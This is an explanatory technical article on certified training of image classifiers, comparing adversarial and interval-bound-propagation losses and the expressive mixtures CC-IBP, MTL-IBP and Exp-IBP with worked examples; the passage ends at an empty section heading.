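# Expressive losses in certified training: mixing an adversarial loss with a verified loss

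## The worst-case loss and the two bounds on it

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer program can prove they resist small changes to the input. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture, compute one score per class (a logit) and predict the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. In certified training the loss has to cover the picture and every slightly altered version of it, but nobody can compute the highest loss among all those versions, the worst-case loss, for a network of useful size. An expressive loss mixes two estimates of the worst-case loss, one from an attack, which is too low, and one from a sound bound, which is too high. One coefficient sets the proportion.

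### Perturbations, logit differences and the loss

Small changes matter because networks are very sensitive to them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel of a photograph by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. No viewer would notice, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, assigned the picture to a different class. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. The paper's explanation is that tiny changes add up. If a neuron sums n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, then shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 inputs, so the sum can change a lot even though each pixel barely changes.

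The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to any input coordinate, in either direction. A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The allowed inputs form a box around the original picture, with sides of length 2ε.

Whether the prediction is right at some point of the box depends only on the logit differences. For the correct class y and another class i, the logit difference z_i is the score of y minus the score of i, and the prediction is right when every z_i is positive. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The network gets that probability by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total. Dividing top and bottom by the correct class's term leaves a formula in the logit differences alone:

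L = log(1 + Σ exp(−z_i)), summed over the wrong classes i.

The loss falls whenever any z_i rises, and the bounds below rely on this. A loss below log 2 ≈ 0.693 guarantees a correct prediction, because the sum must then be under 1, so every z_i must be positive.

The worst-case loss is the highest value of L over the whole box. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made its average over the data the thing to minimise:

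min over weights θ of the average of [ max over x′ in the box of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The outer problem is ordinary training, but the inner one is difficult. Finding the lowest logit difference in the box is NP-hard, and De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that computing the worst-case loss exactly is just as hard.

### Attacks: a lower bound

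An attack searches the box for a bad point. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

For logistic regression this lands on the worst point in the box. For a deep network it is a guess from the slope at one place. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size η and clips every coordinate back into the box after each:

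x ← clip(x + η · sign(∇L(x))).

PGD normally starts from a random point in the box, and a careful evaluation runs it many times and keeps the highest loss.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find a much higher loss. They noted that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight and a small, seemingly robust network. PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts found nothing that changed the answer, but exhaustive search found a point in the same box that the network classifies as a two.

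The adversarial loss is the loss at the point the attack finds. If that point lies inside the box, the adversarial loss can't exceed the worst-case loss, which is the maximum over the box. Researchers occasionally let the attack search a larger box. When De Palma and colleagues trained for a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, they let the attack search a radius of 4.2/255, so the adversarial loss could exceed the worst-case loss over the smaller box.

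### Interval bound propagation: an upper bound

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes the whole box through the network at once. At each layer it computes, for every neuron, an interval guaranteed to contain the neuron's value for all inputs in the box. Gowal and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

1. At the input, each interval has midpoint μ = x and radius r = ε.
2. A linear layer (fully connected or convolutional) maps v to Wv + b. The new midpoint is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values appear because, at the extreme, each input moves in whichever direction pushes the output outward.
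3. A ReLU, max(v, 0), never decreases as v grows, so IBP applies it to the two ends of the interval. An interval [−1, 1] becomes [0, 1].
4. The last linear layer absorbs the subtraction that turns scores into logit differences. Bounding each score separately and subtracting afterwards would give a looser result, because it would set the correct score to its minimum and a rival to its maximum even where both depend on the same neurons.

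What comes out is a lower bound on every logit difference, for roughly the cost of two ordinary passes through the network. Put these lower bounds into the cross-entropy formula and the result is the verified loss. At every point of the box each true z_i is at least its bound, and the loss falls as z_i rises, so the loss at every point is at most the verified loss. The same then goes for the maximum:

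adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

The right-hand gap arises partly because intervals discard the connections between neurons, so IBP allows combinations of values that no input produces. The resulting error can grow exponentially with depth (Balauca, Müller et al., 2024, *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*). The gap also arises because the verified loss adds up the worst case for each wrong class as if one input could achieve them all, but the image that looks most like a cat is probably not the one that looks most like a truck.

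### A network small enough to do by hand

Take two classes, one input and two hidden neurons, with the single logit difference

z(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(−x).

The clean input is 0 and the radius is 1, so the box is the interval [−1, 1]. At the clean input, z is 2 and the loss is 0.127. Moving away from 0 lowers z at a rate of 1 to the right and 1.5 to the left, so the true minimum of z is 0.5, at x = −1. The worst-case loss is log(1 + e^−0.5) = 0.474. The prediction is correct everywhere in the box.

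If PGD starts at x = 0.3, every step goes right because the loss rises in that direction. The search reaches the edge at x = 1 and stays there, with z = 1 and an adversarial loss of 0.313. Starts on the negative side reach x = −1, so one random start misses that point half the time, and ten restarts all miss it about once in a thousand. Restarts solve the problem with little compute here because the box has only two corners, whereas the box around a 32 × 32 colour picture has 2 to the power 3,072.

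IBP first computes intervals for x and −x, which are both [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, both intervals are [0, 1], with midpoint 0.5 and radius 0.5. The last layer has weights −1 and −1.5 and adds 2, so the midpoint of z is 2 − 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 and its radius is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. The interval for z is therefore [−0.5, 2]. The upper end is exact, but z cannot reach the lower end, because both ReLUs would have to output 1, which requires x = 1 and x = −1 at the same time. The verified loss is log(1 + e^0.5) = 0.974, which is above the worst-case loss of 0.474 and the adversarial loss of 0.313.

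The example also shows how each loss changes the weights in training. Let a and b be the two weights that equal 1 and 1.5 here. The true minimum is 2 − max(a, b), so the worst case depends only on the larger weight. IBP's lower bound is 2 − a − b, so training on the verified loss shrinks both weights, including a, which doesn't affect the worst case here. An attack stuck on the positive side produces a gradient only for a, so it leaves b unchanged even though b determines the worst case.

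### Proving robustness after training

IBP's bound of −0.5 leaves open whether the small network is robust. Every incomplete verifier computes one set of bounds, and if the lower bounds on all the logit differences are positive, they prove robustness. If any of them is negative, the result is inconclusive.

Some incomplete verifiers are much tighter than IBP. CROWN (DeepPoly is the same method) bounds each ReLU with a straight line above and one below, and substitutes these lines back to the input before evaluating the bound over the input box. On [−1, 1] a ReLU lies below the line (v + 1)/2. Substituting that line for both neurons of the example gives z ≥ 0.75 + 0.25x, whose minimum over the box is 0.5. CROWN gets the exact answer in one pass because it keeps the dependence of both neurons on the same x.

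Even CROWN's bounds are loose on larger networks, so a complete verifier splits the problem into cases. In the example, it can split on the sign of x. For x between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is always 0 and the first lies in [0, 1], so IBP gives z ≥ 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is always 0, and IBP gives z ≥ 0.5. Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover the box, so IBP is enough to prove the network robust after the split. This method is called branch-and-bound. On image classifiers, it usually splits a ReLU whose input interval straddles zero into an "off" case and an "on" case, bounds each, and keeps splitting the cases that remain undecided. Splitting 20 ReLUs this way can produce about a million cases.

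De Palma and colleagues first try IBP and CROWN, and start branch-and-bound only if both fail, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. They run attacks alongside, because a single misclassified point proves that the network is not robust on that image. Many images can reach the time limit without a result. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, observe that hard cases often cannot be solved within any reasonable computing budget, despite considerable progress in the verifiers.

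Researchers report two percentages for each trained network. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved the classification correct everywhere within the perturbation radius. An input on which the verifier times out counts as a failure, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger verifier can raise it without changing the network. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

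### What the two kinds of training produce

Training on the adversarial loss produces networks that attacks seldom break but verifiers seldom certify. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that certified accuracy was low after adversarial training whichever bounding method they used. De Palma and colleagues illustrate the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best network they cite withstood attacks of radius 4/255 on 57.70% of images, while the best certified accuracy, on a downscaled version of the dataset, was 9.54% at a radius of only 1/255. The comparison is rough because the image sizes differ, but that difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

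Training on the IBP loss has the opposite effect. Gowal and colleagues found that the weights adapt during training until IBP's bounds, which are too loose to be useful on an ordinary network, become fairly tight. They had to raise the radius slowly from zero to keep training stable. Standard accuracy falls because keeping the intervals narrow restricts what the network can compute, just as the verified loss shrank a harmless weight in the small example.

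For the usual benchmarks, the table gives the best plain IBP results that De Palma and colleagues collected from earlier work. The four rows do not all use the same network, and the ImageNet64 result dates from 2018.

| Benchmark | Classes | Training images | Radius | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 2/255 | 68.06 | 56.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 8/255 | 48.94 | 34.97 |
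| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 1/255 | 25.40 | 19.92 |
| ImageNet64 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 1/255 | 15.96 | 6.13 |

CIFAR-10 consists of 32 × 32 colour pictures of objects such as airplanes and cars, and the other two datasets consist of 64 × 64 pictures. Papers often add MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, at radii of 0.1 and 0.3, but nearly every method does well on it and the differences are small. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an IBP-trained network misclassifies about half the unperturbed pictures. That error rate is too high for deployment, and most research since has tried to recover standard accuracy while keeping the proofs.

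Nearly all of these comparisons use one architecture, CNN7. It has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and every layer but the last is followed by BatchNorm (which rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch) and a ReLU. On CIFAR-10 it has about 17 million parameters and 230,000 hidden neurons, which is small for a modern image model but large for a verifier to handle.

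### Why not train with tighter bounds?

Training with CROWN often gives worse results than training with IBP, even though CROWN found the exact worst case in the small example. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 with several bounding methods. IBP, the loosest, reached 86.8% certified accuracy, and CROWN reached 70.2%. Another method, which is provably tighter than IBP on every network, reached 83.7%.

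Their explanation is that tighter bounds such as CROWN's have two problems, both absent from IBP, that make the loss hard to minimize with gradient descent. First, CROWN chooses the line below each ReLU from two candidates, and a tiny change in a weight can flip the choice and make the bound jump. Take ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x in [−1, 1]. As w passes zero from below, CROWN's lower bound drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum stays at 1. This can happen in many places in a large network. Second, CROWN's bounds are rational functions of the weights with very high degree, which creates local optima where training gets stuck.

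Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the same bounds used to train it, so their results may partly reflect the choice of verifier. Balauca and colleagues repeated the comparison with a complete verifier for every network. On a three-layer network, IBP still had the higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, by 37.69% to 36.72% at 2/255 and by 25.72% to 22.97% at 8/255. But on a five-layer network at 2/255, plain CROWN training beat plain IBP by 53.16% to 45.36%, and it reached 54.91% when they smoothed the loss by averaging gradients over slightly perturbed copies of the weights. The difficulty therefore seems to lie at least partly in the optimisation, and to matter most at large radii. They could not test this on CNN7, where computing CROWN's bounds at every training step still takes too much compute. The leading methods on CNN7 all take their verified loss from IBP.

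## What makes a loss expressive, and the three simplest examples

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if changing one coefficient, α, moves the loss continuously from the adversarial loss to the verified loss. On the small example network, α would move it from 0.313 to 0.974, a range that includes the worst-case loss of 0.474. The researchers proved that three very simple formulas qualify.

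### The definition

Write A for the adversarial loss on an image, V for the verified loss on the same image, and L_α for the loss that a family assigns at coefficient α. The family is expressive if these conditions hold:

- A ≤ L_α ≤ V for every α from 0 to 1.
- L_α is continuous in α and never decreases as α grows.
- L_0 = A and L_1 = V.

The condition A ≤ L_α ≤ V is redundant, because a loss that starts at A, ends at V and never decreases as α grows must stay between them. Including it still makes the purpose clear, because the worst-case loss also lies between A and V.

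Because an expressive loss moves continuously from A to V, it takes every value in between, including the worst-case loss. So for every image, some α makes the expressive loss exactly equal to the worst-case loss. Finding that α requires knowing the worst-case loss, and the right α differs between images and shifts as the weights change. Training uses one α for the whole dataset, so at any moment the two losses can match on at most some of the images.

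Because the loss is monotonic in α, raising α always moves it towards the verified loss, so α can be used to tune the loss. The end conditions make plain adversarial training (α = 0) and plain IBP training (α = 1) special cases.

Some training losses that combine an attack with a bound do not meet the definition of expressive. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the adversarial loss plus a weighted penalty called ForwAbs, a stand-in for the IBP loss that takes only one evaluation of the network to compute. The sum equals A when the penalty's weight is zero, but it grows without limit as the weight increases, instead of ending at V.

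All of this assumes that A ≤ V, which holds when the attack point lies inside the box that IBP covers. De Palma and colleagues broke that condition on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by enlarging the attack box while their IBP bounds still covered only the smaller one. In the example network, an attack with 2.1 times the radius that ends on the negative side reaches x = −2.1, where z is −1.15 and the loss is 1.425. That is above the verified loss of 0.974, so raising α lowers the loss. The formulas below still give a number between the two losses, but the guarantees no longer apply to that image. The same can happen with N-FGSM, a one-step attack that starts from a random point in a box of twice the radius, moves by ε and does not clip the result, so it can end up to 3ε from the image.

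### Mixing differences, losses or logarithms

For each wrong class i, let u_i be the logit difference at the attack point and v_i the IBP lower bound on that difference. If the attack point is inside the box, v_i ≤ u_i. Putting the u_i into the cross-entropy formula gives A, and putting in the v_i gives V.

CC-IBP takes its name from "convex combination", a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. It averages the logit differences and then computes the loss once:

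CC = L(d), with d_i = (1 − α)·u_i + α·v_i.

MTL-IBP computes both losses and averages those. The name refers to multi-task learning, where a network trains on a weighted sum of losses from different tasks:

MTL = (1 − α)·A + α·V.

Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses and exponentiates the result, which amounts to multiplying powers of them:

Exp = exp((1 − α)·log A + α·log V) = A^(1−α) · V^α.

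Written out for cross-entropy, the three turn out to be close relatives. The quantity exp(−z_i) is the probability of class i divided by the probability of the correct class, in other words the odds of class i against the correct one. Let s_i = exp(−u_i) be these odds at the attack point and t_i = exp(−v_i) the odds that IBP cannot rule out. Then:

| Loss | Cross-entropy form |
|---|---|
| CC-IBP | log(1 + Σ s_i^(1−α) · t_i^α) |
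| MTL-IBP | log[(1 + Σ s_i)^(1−α) · (1 + Σ t_i)^α] |
| Exp-IBP | [log(1 + Σ s_i)]^(1−α) · [log(1 + Σ t_i)]^α |

Each row contains a weighted geometric mean, p^(1−α)·q^α, taken at a different step. CC-IBP takes it for each class before summing over classes, MTL-IBP after the sum but before the logarithm, and Exp-IBP after the logarithm. When α is strictly between 0 and 1, the three losses are equal only if the attack and the bounds agree.

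### One training step

The code for all three losses is almost identical. In outline:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    x_adv = attack(x, y)                     # then held fixed
    u = logit differences at x_adv
    v = IBP lower bounds on the differences over the box of radius ε
    A = log(1 + Σ exp(-u_i))
    V = log(1 + Σ exp(-v_i))

    CC-IBP:    loss = log(1 + Σ exp(-((1-α)·u_i + α·v_i)))
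    MTL-IBP:   loss = (1-α)·A + α·V
    Exp-IBP:   loss = A^(1-α) · V^α

    total = average loss over the batch + c · (sum of |w| over the weights w)
    update the weights along the negative gradient of total
```

The mixing takes very little compute compared with the attack and the IBP bounds, so the three losses take about the same time to train.

The last term of the total is an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, with a coefficient c that the researcher sets separately from α. The penalty pushes the weights toward zero, which makes IBP's intervals narrower. It is not part of the definition of expressivity. When c is above zero, the total at α = 0 is the adversarial loss plus the penalty, so only the averaged part of the total satisfies the definition's conditions.

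When the radius is zero, u and v are identical, so all three losses reduce to ordinary cross-entropy for any α. A schedule that slowly raises the radius from zero, like the one Gowal and colleagues needed for IBP, therefore starts with ordinary training under any of these losses, and the losses gradually diverge as the radius grows.

### Why all three qualify, and how they compare in size

De Palma and colleagues prove that each loss is expressive, and the arguments are short.

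MTL-IBP can be rewritten as A + α·(V − A), a straight line in α that starts at A and ends at V. Its slope, V − A, is never negative because A ≤ V. The proof uses no other property of the loss.

Exp-IBP can be rewritten as A·(V/A)^α. Since V/A is at least 1, the loss is continuous and never decreases as α grows from 0, where it equals A, to 1, where it equals V. This form requires A to be positive. In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy always is, because the odds of a wrong class are never exactly zero. But a computer can round a very small loss to zero, and the gradient then involves a division by zero, which an implementation has to guard against.

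For CC-IBP, the mixed difference is d_i = u_i − α·(u_i − v_i), which never increases as α grows. Cross-entropy rises whenever a logit difference falls, so the loss never decreases as α grows. The loss is continuous because cross-entropy is, and d equals u at α = 0 and v at α = 1.

The same paper shows that MTL-IBP is never the smallest of the three losses. It is at least as large as CC-IBP because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logit differences, so its value at an average of two points (CC-IBP) is at most the average of its values at those points (MTL-IBP). The same conclusion follows from writing out the cross-entropies and applying Hölder's inequality, by which a sum of geometric means is at most the geometric mean of the sums.

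Exp ≤ MTL follows from the logarithm, which is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Applied to A and V,

log((1 − α)·A + α·V) ≥ (1 − α)·log A + α·log V.

The left side is log MTL and the right side is log Exp. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, Exp ≤ MTL.

### The example network again

The attack that started at x = 0.3 ended at x = 1 with a logit difference of 1, and IBP gave a lower bound of −0.5. At α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages these two logit differences to get 0.25, so its loss is log(1 + e^−0.25) = 0.576. MTL-IBP averages the adversarial loss, 0.313, and the IBP loss, 0.974, to get 0.644. Exp-IBP takes the square root of the product of those two losses, which is 0.552.

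All three overestimate the worst-case loss of 0.474 at this setting, and each matches it at a different α. MTL-IBP matches it at α = (0.474 − 0.313)/(0.974 − 0.313) = 0.243. CC-IBP matches it when the mixed difference 1 − 1.5α equals the true minimum of 0.5, which gives α = 0.333. Exp-IBP matches it at α = log(0.474/0.313)/log(0.974/0.313) = 0.365. An α of 0.3 would be too high for MTL-IBP here and too low for the other two, so comparing the methods at equal α is unfair.

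If the attack had started on the negative side, it would have found x = −1, the true worst point. A would then equal the worst-case loss, and all three formulas would overestimate that loss for every α above 0. The appropriate amount of verified loss depends on how often the attack misses the worst point, which varies from image to image.

### Exp-IBP against CC-IBP

On the example network Exp-IBP is below CC-IBP. With two classes it always is, for any attack difference, any bound and any α. To see this, let g(z) = log(1 + s) with s = exp(−z), the loss as a function of the single logit difference. CC-IBP evaluates g at an average of two points, and Exp-IBP is the weighted geometric mean of g at those points. So Exp ≤ CC everywhere if log g is concave, which is the case when g·g″ ≤ (g′)². The derivatives are

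g′ = −s/(1 + s) and g″ = s/(1 + s)²,

and after cancelling, the condition becomes log(1 + s) ≤ s. That is true for every positive s.

The result can fail with three classes. Suppose the attack finds logit differences of (0, 5) and IBP gives bounds of (0, −1). At the attack point, the network ties with one wrong class and beats the other by 5, but the IBP bounds leave open the possibility that the second wrong class wins somewhere in the box. With α = 0.5, CC-IBP mixes the differences to (0, 2) and returns log(2 + e^−2) = 0.759. The adversarial loss is 0.697 and the verified loss is 1.551, so Exp-IBP returns 1.040 and MTL-IBP returns 1.124.

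The tied class adds a constant 1 to the sum inside the logarithm, so the loss as a function of the remaining difference is log(2 + s) instead of log(1 + s). The condition for concavity becomes 2·log(2 + s) ≤ s, which fails for every s below about 3.36. In the example, s runs from e^−5 to e, about 2.72, so the condition fails along the whole path from the attack to the bound. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, and on real data either loss can be larger.

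### What each loss does to the weights

Training never uses the value of the loss directly. It uses the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. For MTL-IBP the gradient mixes the two gradients in fixed proportions:

∇MTL = (1 − α)·∇A + α·∇V.

Every image contributes its verified gradient with the same weight α, however well or badly the network does on it. For Exp-IBP the weights depend on the losses themselves:

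∇Exp = (1 − α)·(V/A)^α·∇A + α·(A/V)^(1−α)·∇V.

The factor (A/V)^(1−α) is at most 1 and shrinks as the adversarial loss falls. With α = 0.5, Exp-IBP multiplies the verified gradient by 0.354 for an image with A = 1 and V = 2. For an image on which the attack clearly fails, with A = 0.01 and the same V, the multiplier is 0.035. MTL-IBP uses 0.5 for both images. The factor on ∇A grows as A falls, but ∇A shrinks in proportion to A, so their product also goes to zero. Images that resist the attack therefore have little effect on Exp-IBP training, even if IBP is far from proving them robust.

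Shrinking the verified gradient when the attack fails has some justification. IBP's bounds are loose, and a network that resists the attack on an image may well be robust there, in which case branch-and-bound can perhaps prove it later without further narrowing of the intervals. But a low adversarial loss only means that one attack found nothing, and in the example network an attack started at x = 0.3 missed the worst point every time. The verified gradient is therefore also smallest on images where the attack missed a weakness.

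Exp-IBP also reduces the influence of very large verified losses, which are common when the intervals are wide. With A = 1, V = 50 and α = 0.5, the MTL loss is 25.5, 25 of which comes from the verified loss, while the Exp loss is 7.07 and its weight on the verified gradient is 0.071.

CC-IBP works class by class. Let p_i be the probability of wrong class i when the logit differences take their mixed values d_i. Then

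∇CC = −Σ p_i·[(1 − α)·∇u_i + α·∇v_i].

The same p_i multiplies the attack's difference and IBP's bound, whereas MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP compute one set of probabilities at the attack point and another from the bounds. The table shows the effect of this difference in the three-class example. It gives the size of the gradient with respect to each bound at α = 0.5, which is how strongly training pushes that bound upwards.

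| Loss | Push on the bound of the tied class (0) | Push on the bound of the other class (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 0.106 | 0.288 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.071 | 0.193 |
| CC-IBP | 0.234 | 0.032 |

MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP push hardest on the class with the worst bound, which is the bigger obstacle to an IBP proof. CC-IBP pushes hardest on the class that ties with the correct class at the attack point. It barely pushes on the other, because the correct class's lead of 5 over it at that point raises the mixed difference to 2. In effect, CC-IBP applies Exp-IBP's discount to individual classes instead of whole images. This avoids unnecessary training pressure if the bound of −1 only reflects IBP's looseness, but if the attack missed a real weakness against that class, CC-IBP is slow to fix it.

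In the two-class network, the worst case depends only on the weight b = 1.5, and the result of the stuck attack depends only on a = 1. The next table lists the derivative of each loss with respect to each weight, again at α = 0.5. Gradient descent shrinks a weight in proportion to its derivative.

| Loss | Value | Derivative for a | Derivative for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0 |
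| Exp-IBP | 0.552 | 0.414 | 0.176 |
| CC-IBP | 0.576 | 0.438 | 0.219 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.644 | 0.446 | 0.311 |
| Verified | 0.974 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Worst-case | 0.474 | 0 | 0.378 |

All three mixtures shrink b, which the adversarial loss leaves unchanged, and they shrink a less than the verified loss does. But they still shrink a faster than b, although a is harmless. This remains true when α is chosen so that each mixture equals the worst-case loss, 0.474. At those settings, the derivatives with respect to a and b are 0.355 and 0.151 under MTL-IBP, 0.378 and 0.126 under CC-IBP, and 0.369 and 0.111 under Exp-IBP, while those of the worst-case loss are 0 and 0.378.

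### What the definition leaves free

The definition restricts the value of the loss for given weights, but between the two ends it does not directly limit the gradients. This is why three families that all satisfy it can treat the same image so differently. De Palma and colleagues show that SABR, a training method that applies IBP to a small box around an attack point, also satisfies the definition, although its formula does not contain a weighted average.

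The definition also allows any upper bound on the worst-case loss to serve as V. IBP is the usual choice, but CROWN or a verifier looser than IBP would also give an expressive loss. On the example network, CROWN's bound is exact, so using it would lower V from 0.974 to 0.474. The CROWN counterpart of MTL-IBP at α = 0.5 would then be 0.394, below the worst-case loss, whereas MTL-IBP is above it.

The choice of attack is also open, and a bad choice can make the lower end nearly useless. Training with FGSM alone at larger radii can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network keeps resisting FGSM while its accuracy under PGD drops to about zero. A is then small even on images where a slightly better attack succeeds. In their work on attacks, De Palma and colleagues found that Exp-IBP, tuned for the purpose, can prevent this collapse even though its adversarial half still uses a single-step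 attack. The choice of attack can also change V. On CIFAR-10, the same researchers found that networks trained only on attacks had a lower IBP loss the more steps the attack took. They attribute this to multi-step attacks making the network behave more like a linear function around each image, which tightens the bounds.

Finally, the definition says very little about the path from one end to the other. The averages in MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP belong to a larger set called power means,

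((1 − α)·A^k + α·V^k)^(1/k),

where k = 1 gives MTL-IBP and k close to 0 gives Exp-IBP. Every k gives an expressive loss. With k = −1, the harmonic mean, the example network has a loss of 0.474 at α = 0.5, the same as the worst-case loss to three decimals. This is a coincidence, and a different starting point for the attack would undo it. With a very large negative k, the loss stays almost exactly at A until α is nearly 1 and then climbs steeply to V. That family meets every condition in the definition, yet nearly every setting of α amounts to adversarial training.

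A simpler way to get the same behaviour is to replace α in MTL-IBP by α^1000. The new family contains the same losses at different values of α, so the loss at α = 0.25 in the original is now at about α = 0.9986. Someone who tried α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 would train nine networks on almost exactly the adversarial loss and might conclude that the method does nothing.

Relabelling α can't turn Exp-IBP into MTL-IBP, however. On the example network, Exp-IBP at α = 0.365 equals MTL-IBP at α = 0.243. On an image with A = 0.01 and V = 2, Exp-IBP at α = 0.365 equals MTL-IBP at α = 0.030. No single α for MTL-IBP matches both values, so the two losses rank images differently however they are tuned.

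## Earlier mixed losses, and whether the weight should change during training

Researchers were combining a verified loss with another loss years before De Palma and colleagues defined expressive losses. Training on the verified loss alone tends to be unstable because the bounds on an untrained network are very loose, and adding a second loss makes it more stable. Most early methods increased the weight on the verified loss during training. De Palma and colleagues tune this weight, α, but keep it constant throughout training. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers stopped changing the weight too soon.

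### Clean loss plus verified loss

The earliest mixtures contain no attack. They use the clean loss C, the loss on the unperturbed image, which is 0.127 on the example network. In 2018 Mirman, Gehr and Vechev trained on the clean loss plus a fixed multiple of a term computed from bounds:

C + 0.1 · log(1 + exp(−m)),

where m is the lowest of the lower bounds on the logit differences. With two classes the logarithm is exactly the verified loss V. On the example network the total is 0.127 + 0.1 × 0.974 = 0.224, which is less than the adversarial loss of 0.313, so the mixture breaks the condition that an expressive loss stays between A and V. Tuning the 0.1 doesn't repair this, because the sum starts at C and grows without limit.

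Gowal and colleagues used a weighted average:

(1 − κ)·C + κ·V.

κ increased linearly from 0 to 0.5 during the ramp-up, the phase in which the radius grows from zero to its final value. Strictly, this family of losses fails the definition of expressive because κ = 0 gives the clean loss, not the adversarial loss. But the clean image lies inside the box, so one could count leaving it unchanged as a very weak attack. The adversarial loss then equals the clean loss, and the family meets every condition because it is MTL-IBP with that attack.

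The weak attacker has a drawback that shows in the gradients on the example network. At x = 0 the output weights a and b don't affect the score, so the clean loss gives no gradient for them. The mixture at κ = 0.5 therefore gives each weight a derivative of 0.311, half that of the verified loss. MTL-IBP at α = 0.5 adds a gradient for whichever weight the attack exposes. The weight b determines the worst case, and if the attack finds the true worst point, x = −1, the derivative for b rises to 0.500 while that for a stays at 0.311.

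Raising κ and the radius together reduces the verified gradient early in training in two ways, because a smaller κ and a smaller radius each shrink it. Halfway through the ramp-up, the radius is 0.5, and the example network has an IBP bound of 0.75 and a verified loss of 0.387. If the network's weights have not moved, the derivative of the mixture with respect to a is then 0.040, against 0.311 at the end. With κ fixed at 0.5 throughout, it would be 0.080 halfway. So a constant κ already gives a gentle start, because the smaller radius reduces the gradient.

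### CROWN-IBP: changing the bound as well as the weight

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, keeps this schedule for κ and adds another. It takes cheap IBP intervals for the hidden neurons and uses CROWN's straight lines only for the final output, so it costs much less than full CROWN. The verified part of the loss uses an average of the two bounds on each logit difference,

(1 − β)·(IBP bound) + β·(CROWN-IBP bound),

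and β falls linearly from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up. The tighter bounds steady the early epochs, and training finishes on IBP, which is easier to optimise.

On the example network, the CROWN-IBP bound is 0.5, the exact minimum, and the IBP bound is −0.5. As β falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0, the verified loss rises from 0.474 to 0.693 to 0.974. Both bounds are sound, so any weighted average of them is also sound, and β can never bring the loss below the worst-case loss. Only κ can do that, by mixing in the clean loss.

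CC-IBP uses the same kind of average inside the cross-entropy, as De Palma and colleagues point out. They replaced the CROWN-IBP bound with the logit difference at an attack point and kept the coefficient fixed during training. With this replacement, the average ranges from a lower bound to an upper bound instead of between two upper bounds.

### Shi and colleagues drop both schedules

In 2021 Shi and colleagues removed the κ and β schedules and trained on the IBP loss alone, keeping only the gradual increase of the radius. They didn't need the clean loss because they stabilized training in other ways, and their changes have become standard.

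One change Shi and colleagues made was to draw the initial weights from a Gaussian with a much smaller variance than usual, to stop the IBP bounds from growing with depth. Weights usually start with a typical size of 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a neuron. Their signs are random, so the terms of the sum largely cancel and activations stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. IBP uses the absolute values of the weights, which can't cancel, so the radius of the interval grows by a factor on the order of √n per layer. For neurons with 500 inputs that factor is about 20, which makes the bounds useless after seven layers.

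They also added BatchNorm layers to the network and a regulariser that penalises intervals that grow too fast during training and balances the ReLUs that are always on within the box against those that are always off. The balance matters because an always-off ReLU outputs exactly zero, an interval of zero width, so IBP training can make a network easy to bound by switching off its neurons. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the regulariser is multiplied by 1 minus the ratio of the current radius to the final one, so it vanishes when the ramp-up ends.

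De Palma and colleagues built CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP on this training code, including its initialisation and regulariser. Any comparison of their losses with mixtures from before 2021 therefore compares training recipes as well as losses.

### IBP-R: a penalty aimed at branch-and-bound

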